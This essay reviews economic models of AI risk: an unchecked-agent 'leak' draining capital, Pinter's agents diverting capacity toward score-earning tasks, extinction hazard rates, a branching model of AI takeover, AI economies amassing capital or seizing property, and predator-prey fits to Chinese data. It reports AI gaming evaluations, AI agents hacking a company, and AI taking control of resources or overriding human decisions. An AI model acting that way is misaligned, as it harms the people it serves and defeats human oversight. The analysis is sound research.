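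The successor view doesn't help if the economy runs out of capital. λ appears only in the welfare equation, so its value doesn't change whether the leak stops investment, and successors who used up their data centres would have nothing left to consume either. The welfare equation is also an odd way to express concern for AI systems. The leak includes only work that is both unchecked and contrary to human intentions, so an AI system's welfare would count when it misbehaved but not when it did what people wanted.

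### Boom, hidden faults and sudden failure

Catalini and colleagues expect measured GDP to soar at first, as agents write software, trade securities, file lawsuits and arrange deliveries in enormous numbers. Meanwhile, faults accumulate unnoticed. For example, a program passes every test but depends on a component with a security hole, a tutoring system earns high ratings by giving pupils the answers, and an investment fund reports steady profits because it is taking a risk that rarely goes wrong. An unusual event then causes many connected systems to fail together, and the capital stock shrinks sharply. People are left in what Catalini and colleagues call a "Hollow Economy", which may have high nominal wealth but lacks working infrastructure and trustworthy services.

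Very little of this story is in the equations. The paper's production function counts only human work and checked AI work, so unchecked agents can't make output soar. That would require a separate measure of GDP that included the apparent value of bad work. The leak also reduces investment in the year it occurs, so no hidden debt builds up and nothing fails later. A model of delayed failure needs another quantity:

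change in hidden faults = new faults − repairs

It also needs a rule for when the faults cause damage. Suppose that in the 23-year example each leaked dollar also created a dollar of hidden faults, nobody repaired any, and output grew by 2 percent a year. By year 23 the faults would equal 78 percent of a year's output. If they then destroyed that much capital at once, the economy would lose nearly a quarter of its capital stock, which would be a disaster but would leave most of the capital intact.

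The subtraction is also questionable because Catalini and colleagues measure the leak in units of AI labour but subtract it from goods without converting between the two. A data centre that spends a day on useless work wastes electricity and loses the useful work it could have done. The depreciation term already includes the wear on its chips, so the further loss of goods may be small.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, enjoyed the paper but asked whether it was "theory slop". Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 447* that the economic theory seemed more for show than for support, and that parts of the text felt AI-generated. The paper's acknowledgements thank four AI systems for their help. Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives* was more favourable, praising the paper for clearly explaining the problems of large-scale AI.

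Clark's complaint is too harsh about the paper's account of checking, where the equations do add something, but it is fair about the collapse. The paper proves four propositions, about checking, experience, alignment and policy, and none concerns a fall in capital. The formula for p also mistakenly omits a factor that the paper's production function requires. If capital earns a third of income, the formula overstates an agent's contribution by half.

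So far the boom in measured GDP has not appeared either. In *Import AI 459* (June 2026), Clark described a study by economists at the University of Virginia, Anthropic and the Bank of Canada, which found that the AI economy in the United States was growing by about 2,000 percent a year but was hard to see in total GDP. This doesn't refute a forecast about a later stage of AI, but for now the statistics seem to understate AI activity rather than overstate it.

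### Cycle, plateau or collapse

A predator-prey cycle requires the predator to decline when its prey runs out. The capital equation alone does not make the drain on investment shrink as capital falls, so whether a cycle occurs depends on what determines the quantity of AI labour.

| What determines AI activity | Leak | Result for capital |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed schedule, whatever happens to capital | Keeps growing | Falls to zero |
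| A fixed ratio to capital | X = xK | Settles at a lower level, or grows more slowly |
| Its own growth, fed by capital | dX/dt = cKX − mX | Can cycle |

Catalini and colleagues use two of these assumptions in different places. Early in the paper, they assume that computing power is a fixed fraction of capital and that AI labour is proportional to computing power. If alignment and checking are constant, the leak works exactly like extra depreciation. In the simple Solow economy, losing a further 5 percent of capital to the leak every year would lower output as much as halving the saving rate. Output would settle 29 percent lower, without overshooting.

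If machines do all the work, the growth rate becomes sq − δ − x, where q is output per unit of capital. An economy that would otherwise grow by 15 percent a year still grows by 5 percent if it loses 10 percent of its capital to the leak each year. But if it would otherwise grow by less than 1 percent, losing even 1 percent of its capital each year makes it shrink.

In their later, simplified model, Catalini and colleagues take the growth of computing power as given. If the leak grows with computing power, it keeps growing as capital shrinks, until capital reaches zero. But chips and data centres are themselves capital, so this complete collapse would require AI systems to go on consuming resources after the machines that run them had worn out.

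A true predator-prey system needs two changes. The leak has to follow the wolves' equation, as in the last row of the table, and capital has to follow the sheep's:

dK/dt = aK − bKX

The loss of capital then eases as capital runs down. If the leak grows in this way but the capital equation still subtracts a plain X, the economy moves further and further from its resting point until capital reaches zero. Even with both equations corrected, the economy may not cycle once capital has diminishing returns.

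In economic terms, the wolves' equation would describe AI agents that use what they take to buy more computing power and shut down when they can no longer pay for it. Catalini and colleagues hint at this when they mention resources going into the further expansion of AI, but they don't model it.

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, builds a separate model in which losses do affect AI activity. Pinter assumes that AI agents divert some of their computing capacity from useful work to tasks that merely earn them a good score. The more they divert, the greater the chance of an accident that hurts every firm. In one simulation, an accident destroys 20 percent of income. People save less, so AI capacity in the next period is 20 percent smaller. Useful AI work becomes scarcer and more valuable, so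 agents divert less, and the chance of another accident drops from 4.88 to 2.97 percent. The risk rises again as saving rebuilds AI capacity.

This is closer to the predator-prey dynamics of wolves and sheep, except that the accidents happen at random. Without another accident, the economy returns to where it started.

### Whether anyone would pay for checking in time

Pinter finds that market prices restrain diversion even if nobody checks the agents. When agents neglect useful work, output falls and firms want fewer workers, so wages fall. This makes the remaining useful work more profitable, which gives agents whose goals include their firm's profit more reason to do it. The risk of a shared accident weakens this restraint, because an accident would reduce profits but not the agents' scores. With one set of illustrative numbers, the same economy could settle with agents diverting either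 3 or 87 percent of their capacity.

To get more realistic numbers, Pinter asked four AI models for estimates, which imply that agents divert 1 to 7 percent of capacity and that the yearly accident risk is 0.1 to 1.3 percent. Guesses by AI models are weak evidence, and a few of their pessimistic scenarios gave accident risks above 65 percent. But even with 7 percent diversion, AI would have to use resources worth about 14 percent of output before the diverted part reached 1 percent of output, where the 23-year example starts.

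Pinter also assumes that firms know what their agents are pursuing, while the argument of Catalini and colleagues depends on buyers and owners not noticing. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) compares this with the economist George Akerlof's theory of hidden quality, whose standard example is the used-car market. If AI can produce convincing certificates for both good and bad work, both sell at the same price.

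In Akerlof's theory, though, buyers know they can't tell good cars from bad, so they offer less and the market shrinks. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) similarly argues that firms are slower to adopt work assembled by AI agents when checking it is expensive. Cautious buyers would slow the boom before many faults had accumulated. For the drain on investment to grow out of control, buyers must either underestimate the faults or expect someone else to suffer from them.

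To illustrate the second possibility, suppose the unchecked program from the earlier example has a 1 percent chance of causing $100,000 of damage. The expected damage is $1,000, so a $150 check that would catch the fault is worthwhile. But if the firm expects to pay for only a tenth of the damage, the check is worth just $100 to it, so it skips it. If it had to pay for a fifth, the check would be worth $200 and the firm would hire the engineer. Catalini and colleagues make the same argument in general form. They expect thorough checking in medicine, finance and defence, where failures are costly to the firm responsible, and very little where the harm is spread over many people.

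The blog post *Theory Slop* objects that professional rules already provide much of this discipline. Lawyers, doctors and engineers sign off on work and can lose their licences if the work is bad. The post is a weak source, and its author drafted it with AI help, but the objection is reasonable for licensed professions. It applies much less to software, where most work doesn't need sign-off from a licensed professional.

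Insurers could charge careless firms higher premiums, but they need records of past failures to set prices. Catalini and colleagues therefore want standard incident reports and logs that outsiders can audit. Insurers also struggle to cover failures that hit all their customers at once. Courts act only after harm has occurred and someone has traced it to a particular firm, and a bankrupt firm can't pay damages. Markets and courts would therefore probably deal with faults that show up within a year or two and hurt identifiable customers. Slow, widespread faults could escape them, but the drain would threaten investment in the whole economy only if it consisted mostly of such faults.

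Firms also have to choose between spending on more AI and on more checking. In Pinter's model, moving a little money from AI capacity to checking makes people better off. Extra checking on its own may not, because it raises wages, which makes useful AI work less profitable.

Some harm to outsiders is already visible. Pinter mentions that OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident the following month, so this fault did not stay hidden for long.

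### The precedents

Catalini and colleagues describe three past failures as local forerunners of the collapse they fear. One was the Flash Crash of May 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to a large sell order and to each other, and buyers withdrew from the American stock market within minutes. Prices regained most of their losses the same day, and the crash destroyed no machines or buildings.

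Zillow Offers bought houses at prices set with the help of an algorithm. The algorithm overvalued them, and Zillow closed the business in 2021 after heavy losses. The houses still existed, and Zillow bore the losses from trusting the algorithm. If anything, this is an example of a market correcting a hidden fault fairly quickly.

The Texas grid failure of February 2021 fits the theory better. The state's electricity market rewarded cheap power and paid too little for protection against extreme cold. The weakness stayed hidden until a winter storm, when many connected systems failed together. A freeze in 2011 had already caused blackouts in Texas, but that warning had not been enough. However, the 2021 failure had nothing to do with AI, and it was confined to one region that the rest of the country could help.

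None of the three reduced the capital stock of a whole economy. A stronger precedent, which the paper mentions only in passing, is the complex mortgage securities that banks sold before the crash of 2008. Investors accepted the securities' good ratings as proof of quality, and the insurer AIG sold protection against their failure so cheaply that it needed a government rescue. Buyers and insurers worldwide misjudged the same hidden fault for several years, causing a global recession, but the world economy was growing again by 2010.

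## Permanent collapse: extinction, takeover and humans outcompeted for resources

Some economists study AI disasters from which humanity would never recover, unlike the 2008 crash, when the people, factories and knowledge behind earlier growth survived and allowed the world economy to recover. In some of their models, growth compounds until a single event kills everyone or permanently ends human control. In others, total output keeps growing but people lose their share of it.

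### A constant chance of catastrophe

A hazard rate is the chance per year that a one-time catastrophe occurs, given that it has not occurred yet. If the hazard rate m stays the same,

chance of surviving T years = (1 − m)^T

With a hazard rate of 1 percent a year, the chance of surviving 30 years is 0.99³⁰, or 74 percent, so the chance of catastrophe is 26 percent. It is less than 30 percent because the risk in later years matters only if people survive the earlier ones. Over 75 years, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent.

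Economists usually leave the capital equation alone and put the hazard into the formula for total welfare:

welfare = ∫ e^(−ρt) × M(t) × u(C) dt

Here u(C) is the benefit people get from consuming C, ρ is the discount rate, and M(t) is the chance that humanity survives until time t. If the hazard rate is a constant m, then M(t) = e^(−mt), which has the same effect as raising the discount rate by m.

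If people keep saving as before, a hazard of permanent collapse doesn't change the path of output before the catastrophe. GDP therefore can't reveal whether an economy faces the hazard, whereas in a boom-and-bust model falling wages or investment would give some warning. Even survival is weak evidence of safety. Someone who initially thinks the annual hazard is equally likely to be zero or 1 percent should still give the 1 percent figure a 43 percent chance after 30 years without a catastrophe.

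Growiec and Prettner (2025) conclude in *The Paradox of Doom* that a greater threat of extinction gives people less reason to invest in avoiding it, because the hazard adds to the rate at which they discount the future. If the ordinary discount rate and the hazard are both 1 percent, the whole future is worth as much as 50 years at today's standard of living, and cutting the hazard by a tenth of a percentage point adds 2.6 years. With a hazard of 5 percent, the future is worth less than 17 years, and the same cut adds only 0.3. But removing the hazard completely adds 50 years in the first case and 83 in the second, so the paradox applies to small reductions in the hazard and not to eliminating it.

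### How much risk growth could justify

In a talk summarised by the Princeton Bendheim Center for Finance (2023), Charles Jones said that AI differs fundamentally from nuclear weapons because it offers enormous benefits along with the risk of extinction. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) works out how long a society should keep using such a technology. In his simplest model, each year of AI use raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to use AI and then stays at the consumption level it has reached.

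Jones values a year of life at about six times what a person consumes in a year. One more year of AI therefore brings a gain worth 10 percent of a year's consumption, against an expected loss of 1 percent of six, or 6 percent. It is worth continuing until

value of a year of life / yearly consumption = growth rate / hazard rate

With these numbers, the right-hand side is 10. The left-hand side starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less need for extra consumption. How fast it rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption is worth the same, and if γ is 2, each doubling is worth half as much as the one before.

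| Hazard rate | Years of AI use, γ = 1 | Total risk accepted | Years of AI use, γ = 2 | Total risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 140 | 50% | 11 | 5% |
| 1% | 40 | 33% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 2% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

The middle row gives Jones's own case, and the other rows apply the same formula. The Digital Speaker's *AI* reports his result that people might accept a one-in-three chance of catastrophe for a 50-fold rise in income. That result requires a γ of 1, but most estimates of how people value consumption put γ higher. With a γ of 2, society should stop after consumption has risen by 57 percent. Even infinite consumption would then justify at most a one-in-seven risk, whereas with a γ of 1 it would justify any risk short of certain death.

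The acceptable risk rises a lot if AI also cures diseases, because people are then trading one risk of death for another. If AI would double someone's remaining lifespan and she cared only about her expected years of life, she would accept up to a 50 percent chance of dying immediately. But this calculation counts only people already alive, and extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing.

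There is also no reason to wait in Jones's simple model, because the hazard per year of use never falls. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, a post for effective altruists, adds the option of pausing. An August 2025 correction says the original code missed cases in which pausing was the best choice.

### What could follow an AI takeover

*The Economics of p(doom)*, also by Growiec and Prettner, sets out a series of branches. Transformative AI arrives with probability p₁. If it arrives, it takes over the most important decisions with probability p₂. If it takes over, its goals conflict with human welfare with probability p₃. If they don't conflict at first, it may still be impossible to correct when circumstances or its own goals change, with probability p₄. The chance of extinction or permanent loss of human control is then

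p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

| Outcome | Growth | Chance if every branch is 50–50 |
|---|---|---|
| No transformative AI | About 1.75% a year | 50% |
| Transformative AI, people stay in charge | Faster, but slow human decisions limit it | 25% |
| Takeover, goals conflict with human welfare | Human consumption ends | 12.5% |
| Takeover, goals fit at first but nobody can correct them | Perhaps 20–30% a year, then disaster | 6.25% |
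| Takeover, goals fit and stay correctable | Perhaps 20–30% a year indefinitely | 6.25% |

The 20 to 30 percent range comes from the historical growth of computing power. Growiec (2026) adds in *The Economics of Transformative AI* that growth could be even faster if AI moved from today's chips to a new kind of hardware that accumulates more quickly.

This scheme rules out explosive growth without a takeover because it makes the strong assumption that people slow everything else down when they make the big decisions. Shareholders already leave nearly all decisions to managers while keeping the right to dismiss them, and people might be able to supervise AI in a similar way. The explosive models of Erdil and Besiroglu and of Davidson and colleagues contain no takeover. If growth of 30 percent is possible with people in charge, society doesn't have to choose between slow growth and the risk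 of extinction.

Growiec and Prettner describe five ways for a takeover to go wrong. In the simplest, the AI doesn't care about people, and the capital equation becomes

dK/dt = Y − C† − δK

where C† is whatever the AI wants more of, such as the paperclips in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment. Human consumption has dropped out of the equation, so capital and output could go on growing after everyone was dead. The AI could also pursue a goal that leaves out something people need, such as fresh water, or one that includes something lethal, such as an irresistible drug. It could stop working after people had forgotten how to run the economy without it. This is the one case that resembles a bust, because the survivors might be able to rebuild.

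The remaining danger is that side effects of growth, such as pollution or people's loss of purpose, gradually raise the hazard rate. In one version the hazard is ε times the logarithm of consumption. If it starts at zero and consumption grows at the rate g, humanity's expected survival time is

√(π/(2εg))

With an ε of 0.001, that is 280 years if consumption grows at 2 percent a year, and 72 years if it grows at 30 percent. But a richer society may also spend more on safety, and earlier work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell found that the hazard could rise for a while and then fall. If the hazard stays at 1 percent a year, extinction is eventually certain. If it starts at 1 percent and falls by 3 percent of its value each year, the chance that extinction ever happens is 28 percent. Growiec and Prettner expect that an AI people can correct would spend more on safety as the danger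 grew, while one with fixed goals would ignore the danger.

### The tolerable risk and the price of safety

Growiec and Prettner then calculate the highest risk that a planner acting for everyone would accept. In their main case, γ is 1.5, people discount the future at 3 percent a year, and AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent. The planner would accept at most a 0.28 percent chance of immediate extinction. (One passage of the paper misprints this as 0.0028 percent.) The planner would accept certain extinction only if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. The two limits are equivalent because, with 3 percent discounting, the years after year 196 carry about 0.28 percent of the total weight.

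The 0.28 percent depends heavily on the minimum consumption people are assumed to need to survive. Their formula for u(C) measures consumption as a multiple of that minimum, and the published results can be reproduced only if people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum. The 47,000 is presumably yearly consumption in dollars, which would mean that a person could survive on one dollar a year. At that multiple, a year of life is worth about 430 times a year's consumption, whereas Jones uses six. With Jones's value and everything else unchanged, the tolerable risk is about 16 percent.

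A threshold well below 16 percent may still be right. Jones's value reflects the risks people take with their own lives, and extinction would be worse than the same number of separate deaths. But that argument would have to justify a value 70 times as high. Readers can test such changes with the replication files that Growiec and Prettner published in May 2026.

Their results on spending are less sensitive. They assume a γ of 1 here, which makes people more willing to gamble, and ask what share of consumption people would give up every year, forever, to remove the risk.

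| Risk removed | Share of consumption people would give up |
|---|---|
| 10% chance of immediate extinction | 87.5% |
| The same, plus a 10% chance of extinction after 50 years | 94% |
| 1% chance of each | 25% |

Jones's value of life would lower the first figure only to 80 percent. Even after giving up 87.5 percent of their consumption, these people would be back at today's standard of living in about seven years, because their economy grows by 30 percent a year.

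Nobody knows how to buy complete safety, so these figures are upper limits on worthwhile spending. A simpler estimate leaves out future growth. If a year of life is worth six years' consumption, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth about 6 percent of consumption a year for the rest of a person's life, and research that only halved the risk would be worth 3 percent. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020. Spending has grown since then, but even a thousand times the 2020 amount would be less than a tenth of a percent of world output. The case for spending more therefore holds under much more cautious assumptions than theirs.

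### Guessed probabilities

All the hazard rates are guesses, because AI has never caused an extinction and there is no record to estimate from. Jones's 1 percent a year is an assumption, and SIEPR's *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise*, from the Stanford institute where he is a senior fellow, describes his calculation as back-of-the-envelope math. Growiec and Prettner list estimates of p(doom) that range from below 0.01 percent, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to above 95 percent, by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

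They concede this, calling their own branch probabilities illustrations. Instead of predicting p(doom), they calculate the highest acceptable risk, which readers can compare with whichever estimate they believe. This is reasonable, but the threshold also depends on assumptions. If it is 0.28 percent, nearly every estimate on their list is a reason not to build transformative AI, including the 0.38 percent they attribute to "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. The 10 to 25 percent given by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could support either decision if the threshold is 16 percent.

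Jones's conclusions depend on the guess more directly. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance that AI causes human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at about 3 percent, or 0.04 percent a year. With that hazard and a γ of 2, Jones's formula would allow 36 years of AI use instead of 4.5. The true figure may well be higher than the Metaculus forecast, because forecasters have little reason to predict extinction when nobody would be left to reward them for being right.

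Growiec (2024), in *Existential risk from transformative AI*, also addresses the objection of "Pascal's mugging", in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss is taken to justify any expense. The objection has little force against a risk of several percent, which is high enough for people to buy insurance against in ordinary life, though it would be serious if the risk were one in a billion.

### Two populations competing for resources

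People could also lose out without any takeover. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, treats people and AI agents symmetrically, as two populations that both contribute to the economy and both use up scarce resources. People need food and machines need electricity. In later slides, Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, gives each population its own equation. In one version they are

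next period's machines = (1 − δ) × machines + new machines

next period's human capital = G(x) × human capital

Human capital is the number of people adjusted for their skills, and x is the amount of resources each person gets. If x is too low, G is less than one and human capital shrinks.

Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population grows until most people have barely enough to eat. Growth in the number of machines could also push wages down to what people need to survive, or lower. As an invented example, suppose a person needs 0.2 hectares of farmland for her food, while a machine that does the same job needs 0.02 hectares of solar panels and costs nothing else. Investors keep adding machines as long as each one earns more than the rent on its land. Rents rise and pay falls until a machine earns just enough to cover that rent. A person doing the same job then earns only enough to rent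 a tenth of the land needed to feed her, even though the economy is producing more than ever.

Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* reports Korinek's view that life would become unlivable for the vast majority of people unless someone took corrective action. In his slides, he compares their position to that of American farm horses after the tractor arrived. The comparison fits people who live only on wages. Unlike horses, however, people can own land and vote, and anyone who owned a few hectares in this example would grow rich from rising rents. The danger is greatest for people without property in countries that do not redistribute income.

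The process could continue despite a shortage of human customers, which stops it in Imas's model. Machines need electricity, repairs and replacement parts, and building more of them creates demand for chips and factories, so machines can use the output themselves. The economy may even grow faster without human buyers, because the output they would have consumed can go into new machines. With the American ratio of output to capital, 0.29, and 5 percent depreciation, a fully automated economy that reinvests 20 percent of its output grows by less than 1 percent a year. If it reinvests everything, it grows by 24 percent. Someone or something still has to want the expansion, but that could be an AI agent with a goal that more resources would help it achieve.

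When wolves eat too many sheep, the wolves starve and the sheep recover. Humans and machines in Korinek's model instead compete for resources. Once machines can do all the work, they no longer depend on humans, so their numbers don't fall when the human population does, and the human population doesn't recover.

### An AI economy beside the human one

In their 2026 paper on redistribution, Growiec and colleagues describe a milder case in which AI systems control their own income and invest it. Companies might give them this control to stay competitive, or the systems might take it, perhaps by using people as front men. As long as the AI systems respect human property, a human economy and an AI economy accumulate capital side by side.

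Suppose AI systems start with 1 percent of all capital and increase their holdings by 20 percent a year, while people increase theirs by 2 percent. The AI systems own half of all capital after 28 years and 97 percent after 50. By then people own 2.7 times as much capital as they did at the start, but only 3 percent of the total. Growiec and colleagues point out that, for the human population, this is the same as foreigners owning the capital. Inequality among people could rise at first and then decline, because the wealth from AI would no longer go to any of them.

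Unlike a pure hazard, this change would be visible decades ahead in statistics on who owns capital, provided the AI systems held their capital openly. It would not be visible in GDP alone, which would show only a boom.

Growiec and colleagues doubt that the arrangement would last on a finite planet. Both economies need energy, land and minerals, and the larger one can outbid the smaller for them, so people's living standards might fall even while their capital was growing. A sufficiently capable AI might also stop respecting human property and take what it needed. In the example, people in year 50 would own 3 percent of the capital and would depend on the owners of the other 97 percent to let them keep it.

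## Whether predator-prey equations cycle, and what Chinese AI data show

The basic predator-prey equations for sheep and wolves give endless booms and busts, whose size depends on the starting numbers. A small change, such as a limit on how many sheep the land can feed, makes the swings die out. This matters for AI because people who describe an AI boom with predator-prey equations usually expect a bust to follow.

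### Crowding ends the cycles

Suppose that both species also limit their own growth:

dx/dt = ax − px² − bxy

dy/dt = cxy − my − qy²

The new terms describe crowding. Sheep compete for grass, which gives −px², and wolves compete for territory, which gives −qy². Diminishing returns slow the growth of capital in the same way.

Koshkin and Meyers (2022), in *Harmonic Oscillators of Mathematical Biology*, compare the basic equations to an oscillator without friction, such as an ideal pendulum. A quantity similar to energy stays constant along every cycle, so the swings never shrink. Crowding acts as friction. If x* and y* are the resting numbers of sheep and wolves, the "energy" is

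V = c(x − x* ln x) + b(y − y* ln y)

and it changes at the rate

dV/dt = −cp(x − x*)² − bq(y − y*)²

The right-hand side is never positive, so V keeps falling until both populations reach the resting point, even if only one species is subject to crowding. Koshkin and Meyers prove the result for a close variant of these equations, in which prey arrive at a constant rate instead of breeding.

The populations can settle directly or in a spiral of shrinking swings. Bors and Stańczy (2026), in *Generalized Kolmogorov systems with applications to astrophysics and biology*, give the standard test, which compares two numbers from the matrix of the system's responses to small disturbances. The approach is direct if the square of the trace is more than four times the determinant. For the equations above, this becomes

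(px* − qy*)² > 4bcx*y*

The term px* is the rate at which the flock would return to its resting size if the number of wolves stayed fixed, and qy* is the corresponding rate for the wolves. The right-hand side measures how strongly the two species affect each other. The populations therefore move directly to their resting sizes if one species settles much faster than the other and they affect each other only weakly, and otherwise spiral toward them.

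The next table adds crowding among the sheep to the earlier example, in which 1,000 sheep and 10 wolves were at rest.

| Sheep the valley can feed | Wolves at rest | Result for small swings |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 10 | Endless cycles of 63 years |
| 5,000 | 8 | Spiral, each swing half as large as the last |
| 2,000 | 5 | Spiral, each swing 9% as large as the last |
| 1,200 | 1.7 | Direct approach |
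| 900 | 0 | Wolves starve and sheep settle at 900 |

*Stochastic population oscillations in spatial predator-prey models* (2011) reports the same sequence as predators get better at catching prey. When they catch too little, they die out. When they catch more, both populations settle directly at steady levels, and when they catch more still, the populations spiral toward those levels.

We can replace the sheep with Solow's economy from the earlier example, where capital settled at 8. Suppose an AI drain grows by consuming capital, shrinks by 10 percent a year without it, and lowers the level at which capital settles to 4. Capital then spirals towards 4 in cycles of about 133 years, with each swing only 3 percent as large as the last. This economy would have one noticeable bust and then almost none, unless new shocks kept disturbing it.

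### What keeps a cycle going

A "limit cycle" is a repeating path that nearby paths approach or leave. Most people who talk about a boom-and-bust economy have a stable limit cycle in mind, where the economy returns to the same cycle after a disturbance. Gasull and Giacomini (2013), in *Some Applications of the Extended Bendixson-Dulac Theorem*, prove that two-species Lotka-Volterra equations have no limit cycles, with or without crowding and whatever the signs of the coefficients. A model therefore needs something beyond these equations to produce a lasting cycle of a definite size.

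One possibility is a predator whose appetite saturates. In the late 1950s the entomologist Crawford Holling had a blindfolded person tap a table for a minute to find sandpaper discs. She found more when there were more discs, but the gains diminished. A wolf also needs time to kill and digest each sheep, so the number it eats is proportional to

x/(h + x)

where h is the flock size at which it eats half its maximum. When the flock is unusually large, the wolves are already nearly full, so each sheep is safer and the flock grows further before the wolves catch up. Ginoux (2018), in *The paradox of Vito Volterra's predator-prey model*, explains that combining this appetite with crowding among the prey can produce a limit cycle, whose size doesn't depend on the starting numbers.

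The cycle appears when the valley can feed more than h + 2x* sheep. If h and x* are both 1,000, the threshold is 3,000 sheep. A richer valley is therefore less stable. Ecologists call this the paradox of enrichment, and *The Geometry of Quasi-Cycles* (2026) traces it to Michael Rosenzweig. An AI drain might behave like this if each agent could waste only a limited amount of resources, however rich the economy was.

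Delay can have the same effect. Fan and Wolkowicz (2020), in *Chaotic dynamics in a simple predator-prey model with discrete delay*, add a delay between a kill and the new predators that result from it. Without the delay, their model always settles. In a valley that can feed 10,000 sheep, their conditions give lasting cycles for delays between about two and ten years. With shorter delays, or longer ones up to 23 years, small swings die out. Above 23 years, the wolves go extinct because too few survive long enough to benefit from the food. For some other values, their simulations show chaotic swings that never repeat.

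Delays of several years are common in an economy, since power stations take years to build and hidden faults can take years to appear. Guerrini, Krawiec and Szydłowski (2020), in *Bifurcations in economic growth model with distributed time delay transformed to ODE*, study a growth model in which investment takes time to become capital. Using an investment equation from earlier work on the French economy, they find stable long cycles for a middle range of growth rates and a return to steady growth outside that range. But delay alone isn't enough to cause cycles. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, a lag in investment only slows the boom, because more output still leads to more capital.

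More complicated models can have several limit cycles at once. *The addicted predator-prey model* (2026) adds opioid addiction to Goodwin's growth cycle, and its simulations produce up to three. Simulated economies that start with larger employment imbalances end up in cycles with wider swings. Anyone forecasting repeated AI busts therefore has to specify what saturates or is delayed, and by how much.

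### The estimate for China

Wang and Hu (2026), in *Governance of Technological Transition*, fit Lotka-Volterra equations to annual Chinese data on AI. They measure AI capital by the funds AI companies raise, physical capital by investment in fixed assets, and labour by the average urban wage multiplied by the number of urban workers. All figures are in billions of yuan.

| Year | AI capital | Physical capital | Labour |
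|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 15.4 | 37,202 | 22,770 |
| 2017 | 31.8 | 39,493 | 25,500 |
| 2018 | 59.3 | 41,822 | 28,210 |
| 2019 | 93.6 | 43,954 | 31,820 |
| 2020 | 138.9 | 45,116 | 34,880 |
| 2021 | 162.1 | 47,300 | 39,700 |
| 2022 | 170.6 | 49,597 | 42,390 |
| 2023 | 213.7 | 50,971 | 44,650 |

With x for AI capital and y for physical capital, their equations are

dx/dt = 3.853x − 0.006965x² − 0.000048xy

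dy/dt = 4.935y − 0.000126y² + 0.007846xy

With y for labour instead, they are

dx/dt = 3.742x − 0.000943x² − 0.000081xy

dy/dt = 4.481y − 0.000187y² + 0.020083xy

AI is the prey in both pairs because it stimulates physical investment and wages, which in turn hold it back. In the model of Catalini and colleagues, AI is the predator. Physical investment and wages would both persist without AI. Physical investment, for example, would settle at about 39,000 billion yuan instead of 51,500.

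| | AI and physical capital | AI and labour |
|---|---|---|
| AI capital at rest | 198 | 187 |
| The other quantity at rest | 51,506 | 44,021 |
| Eigenvalues | −2.29 and −5.57 | −2.52 and −5.89 |

The eigenvalues are the rates at which small disturbances grow or shrink. Both are negative and neither has an imaginary part, so each resting point is a stable node, which the economy approaches without oscillating. The earlier condition gives the same result, since its left-hand side is larger than its right-hand side for both physical capital (26.1 versus 15.4) and labour (64.9 versus 53.5).

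Wang and Hu conclude that Chinese policy is steering the economy towards a steady state and avoiding volatile cycles. But their equations contain no policy variable, and the signs of the fitted coefficients rule out lasting cycles. Both squared terms are negative, so each quantity limits its own growth and any swings die out. Gasull and Giacomini proved that equations of this form cannot produce a limit cycle, whatever their coefficients. At most, the data could have shown the two quantities spiralling towards the steady state instead of approaching it directly.

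They also call the drag on AI weak because its coefficient is tiny. But the coefficient has to be small because it multiplies physical investment, which is about 250 times as large as AI funding. At the resting point, physical investment lowers AI's growth rate by about 2.5 a year, while AI raises physical investment's growth rate by about 1.6. Without the drag from wages, AI capital in the second model would settle near 4,000 billion yuan instead of 187 billion.

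### How the method produces a predator

Eight years of data give only seven year-to-year changes for each regression. Wang and Hu explain the ratio of this year's value to next year's with an equation of the form

x(this year)/x(next year) = intercept + β × x(this year) + γ × y(this year)

They first fit β and γ with the intercept fixed at zero, then set the intercept from the average remaining error. They do this because their growth formula requires a positive intercept, but this fitting method largely determines the result.

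For physical investment, the ratio stayed between 0.94 and 0.97, while investment itself rose by a third over the years used in the regression. Without an intercept, the term for investment also rises by a third, and only the AI term can cancel the increase. This correction then appears in the model as AI stimulating investment. Almost any series that grew much faster than investment would have appeared as prey.

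The AI equation has the opposite problem. In 2016 AI funding was tiny but the ratio was already 0.48, and the AI term accounts for only 0.03 of that. Physical investment has to account for nearly all the rest, which in the model counts as physical investment holding AI back.

Fitting the same published figures with an ordinary intercept reverses this sign. AI and physical investment then help each other, which ecologists call mutualism. But neither effect is statistically significant, so this isn't good evidence of mutualism either. The two series rose almost in step, with a correlation of 0.98, so their effects are very hard to separate with seven observations.

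The close fit that Wang and Hu report provides little evidence about the interaction. Their equation for physical capital has an adjusted R² of 0.9995 and an average error of 1.25 percent. Without an intercept, R² normally measures improvement over a prediction of zero, which is easy to beat. Assuming that investment grows by 4.6 percent every year gives an R² of 0.9998 on that measure and an average error of 1.05 percent. Their wage equation fits better than constant growth, with an average error of 1.75 percent rather than 2.3 percent, but it uses more coefficients.

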